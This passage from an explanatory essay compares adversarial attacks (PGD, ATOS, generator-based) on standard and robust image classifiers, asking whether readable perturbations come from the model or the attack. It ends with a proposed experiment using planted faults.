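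Nobody can yet measure or adjust superposition directly in a real image network, so the ResNet18 experiments measured it indirectly with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rebuild a layer's activations from a short list of learned features. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of robust models more accurately, which suggests that those models have less superposition. In the last stage of the network, images attacked with PGD activated 2.8 times as many features as unaltered ones (351 against 126). Images attacked with FGSM activated only 128, although FGSM can also fool networks.

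The evidence from the small networks is fairly strong, because Gorton and Lewis could change superposition and see vulnerability change with it. For ResNet18 they could only change robustness, and they acknowledge that they can't say how much superposition contributes. Their ResNet18 results also fit Ilyas and colleagues' account. If adversarial training makes a network drop its faint features, the network has fewer features to store, and superposition would fall as a side effect. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also links attacks to interference, using toy models and public datasets.

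Gorton and Lewis also reinterpret the relabelling experiment. They suggest that the small changes contain interfering combinations of features that are useful for ordinary pictures, and that the new network learns from those. The two accounts differ on whether the noise follows patterns in photographs or overlaps inside the network. In both accounts, though, an error can be the sum of many tiny effects, and no single object a person could name would describe it.

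### When the method supplies the structure

A generator trained on photographs tends to produce objects and textures, whatever the attacked model relies on. Suppose a network classifies an image as a fly whenever it contains stripes exactly one pixel wide. An attack that uses the generator would look for a natural-looking texture with such stripes, and might produce a woven basket. A person would conclude that baskets fool the network, although most baskets wouldn't.

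Pasting in photographs of other baskets would reveal the mistake. Something similar may explain why Casper and colleagues' generated patches could make a network label clothing as traffic-related objects, even though almost no natural pictures like them could.

A group penalty can mislead people about location in the same way. Suppose a network relies on a faint pattern spread evenly over the whole picture, so every square matters equally. A penalty on the number of changed groups, as in ATOS, would still push the attack towards changing a few squares strongly, because changing all of them slightly incurs a larger penalty. A map of the attack would suggest that the network depends on those few squares.

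A shift in a saliency map also doesn't show that a grouped attack is special. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, consider maps whose values add up to a label's logit. If the true label's logit is 6 higher than the target's, a successful attack has to change the two labels' maps by at least 6 in total, whether it uses scattered noise or compact regions. They also trained models to keep these maps stable under attack, without training them on the misclassification loss, and the models became robust. This supports the view that stable explanations depend heavily on how the model was trained.

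The readable changes found by attacking a robust model may accurately reflect how that model behaves, but a developer usually wants to understand the standard model already in use. Adversarial training produces a different model, which may not have the same faults.

### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image is a picture altered by the smallest meaningful edit that changes the model's answer. To change the answer from "slug" to "snail", the edit might add a shell. Unlike an adversarial example, a counterfactual may also change what people see in the picture. It is meant to show what the picture must contain for the model to give the other answer.

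Heshmati and colleagues tested four grouped attacks on two robust ImageNet models that rank highly on RobustBench. All the changes were visible. Those from FWnucl looked like noise. StrAttack always fooled the models, but its changes to a picture of a slug had no clear meaning. GSE's changes were more meaningful, but it sometimes failed. ATOS always succeeded, and Heshmati and colleagues judged its changes the most meaningful. In one case, ATOS made both models classify an image as "snail" but changed the image differently for each model. The researchers take this as a sign that the altered images reflect how each model represents the class.

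These examples suggest that readability depends on both the attack and the model. ATOS's changes to images for a standard vision transformer meant little to a person, and the four attacks produced changes of very different quality on the robust models.

But this evidence comes from two photographs, judged by the inventors of one of the attacks. They did not show a plain PGD attack on the same photographs. PGD can produce recognisable features on robust models without grouping, so it is unclear what the group penalty added.

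### The case for each side

The best argument that the model matters is that the same attack, PGD, produces noise on a standard model and recognisable features on a robust one. People's answers shift in the same way. Grouping the changes doesn't produce recognisable features on standard models, as the ATOS pictures show.

The network with planted faults is some evidence that readability comes from the attack. It had no adversarial training, yet a feature-level attack helped reveal all its secret triggers, while TABOR's pixel patterns looked like noise. This matters to developers who won't accept the loss of accuracy from adversarial training and need a method that works on the model they have.

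Both arguments seem right, but they support different uses of a readable picture. Something has to steer the search towards patterns that people can see, and either the model's training or the generator can do it. If the training does, the picture is reasonably good evidence of what that model responds to, but if the generator does, the picture is a guess about the model until someone tests it on new photographs. A group penalty guides the search much less than either, since it only keeps the changes together.

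### An experiment to separate the two influences

None of these studies tested all four combinations on the same pictures with independent judges. Researchers could do so by adapting the planted-fault test:

1. Train a standard and a robust version of one network on the same altered data. Plant one visible fault, such as a fork that produces the answer "cicada", and one faint pattern that people can't see.
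2. Check which faults each version has learned. Adversarial training may well prevent the network from learning the faint one.
3. Attack both versions with PGD, a grouped attack and a generator-based attack, using the same photographs and target labels. Adjust each attack until all of them succeed equally often.
4. Show people the changes without telling them the method. Ask what they see, how sure they are, and which new photographs will fool the model.

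If readability comes mainly from the model, PGD should reveal the fork on the robust version about as often as the generator does, and every attack should do worse on the standard version. If it comes mainly from the attack, the generator should reveal the fork on both versions, and PGD should not reveal it on either.

The faint fault is a check for false explanations. It has no visible cause, so people should report that they can't name one. If the generator's pictures lead them to name an object confidently, but photographs of that object don't fool the model, then the generator has made an invisible cause look like a natural one.
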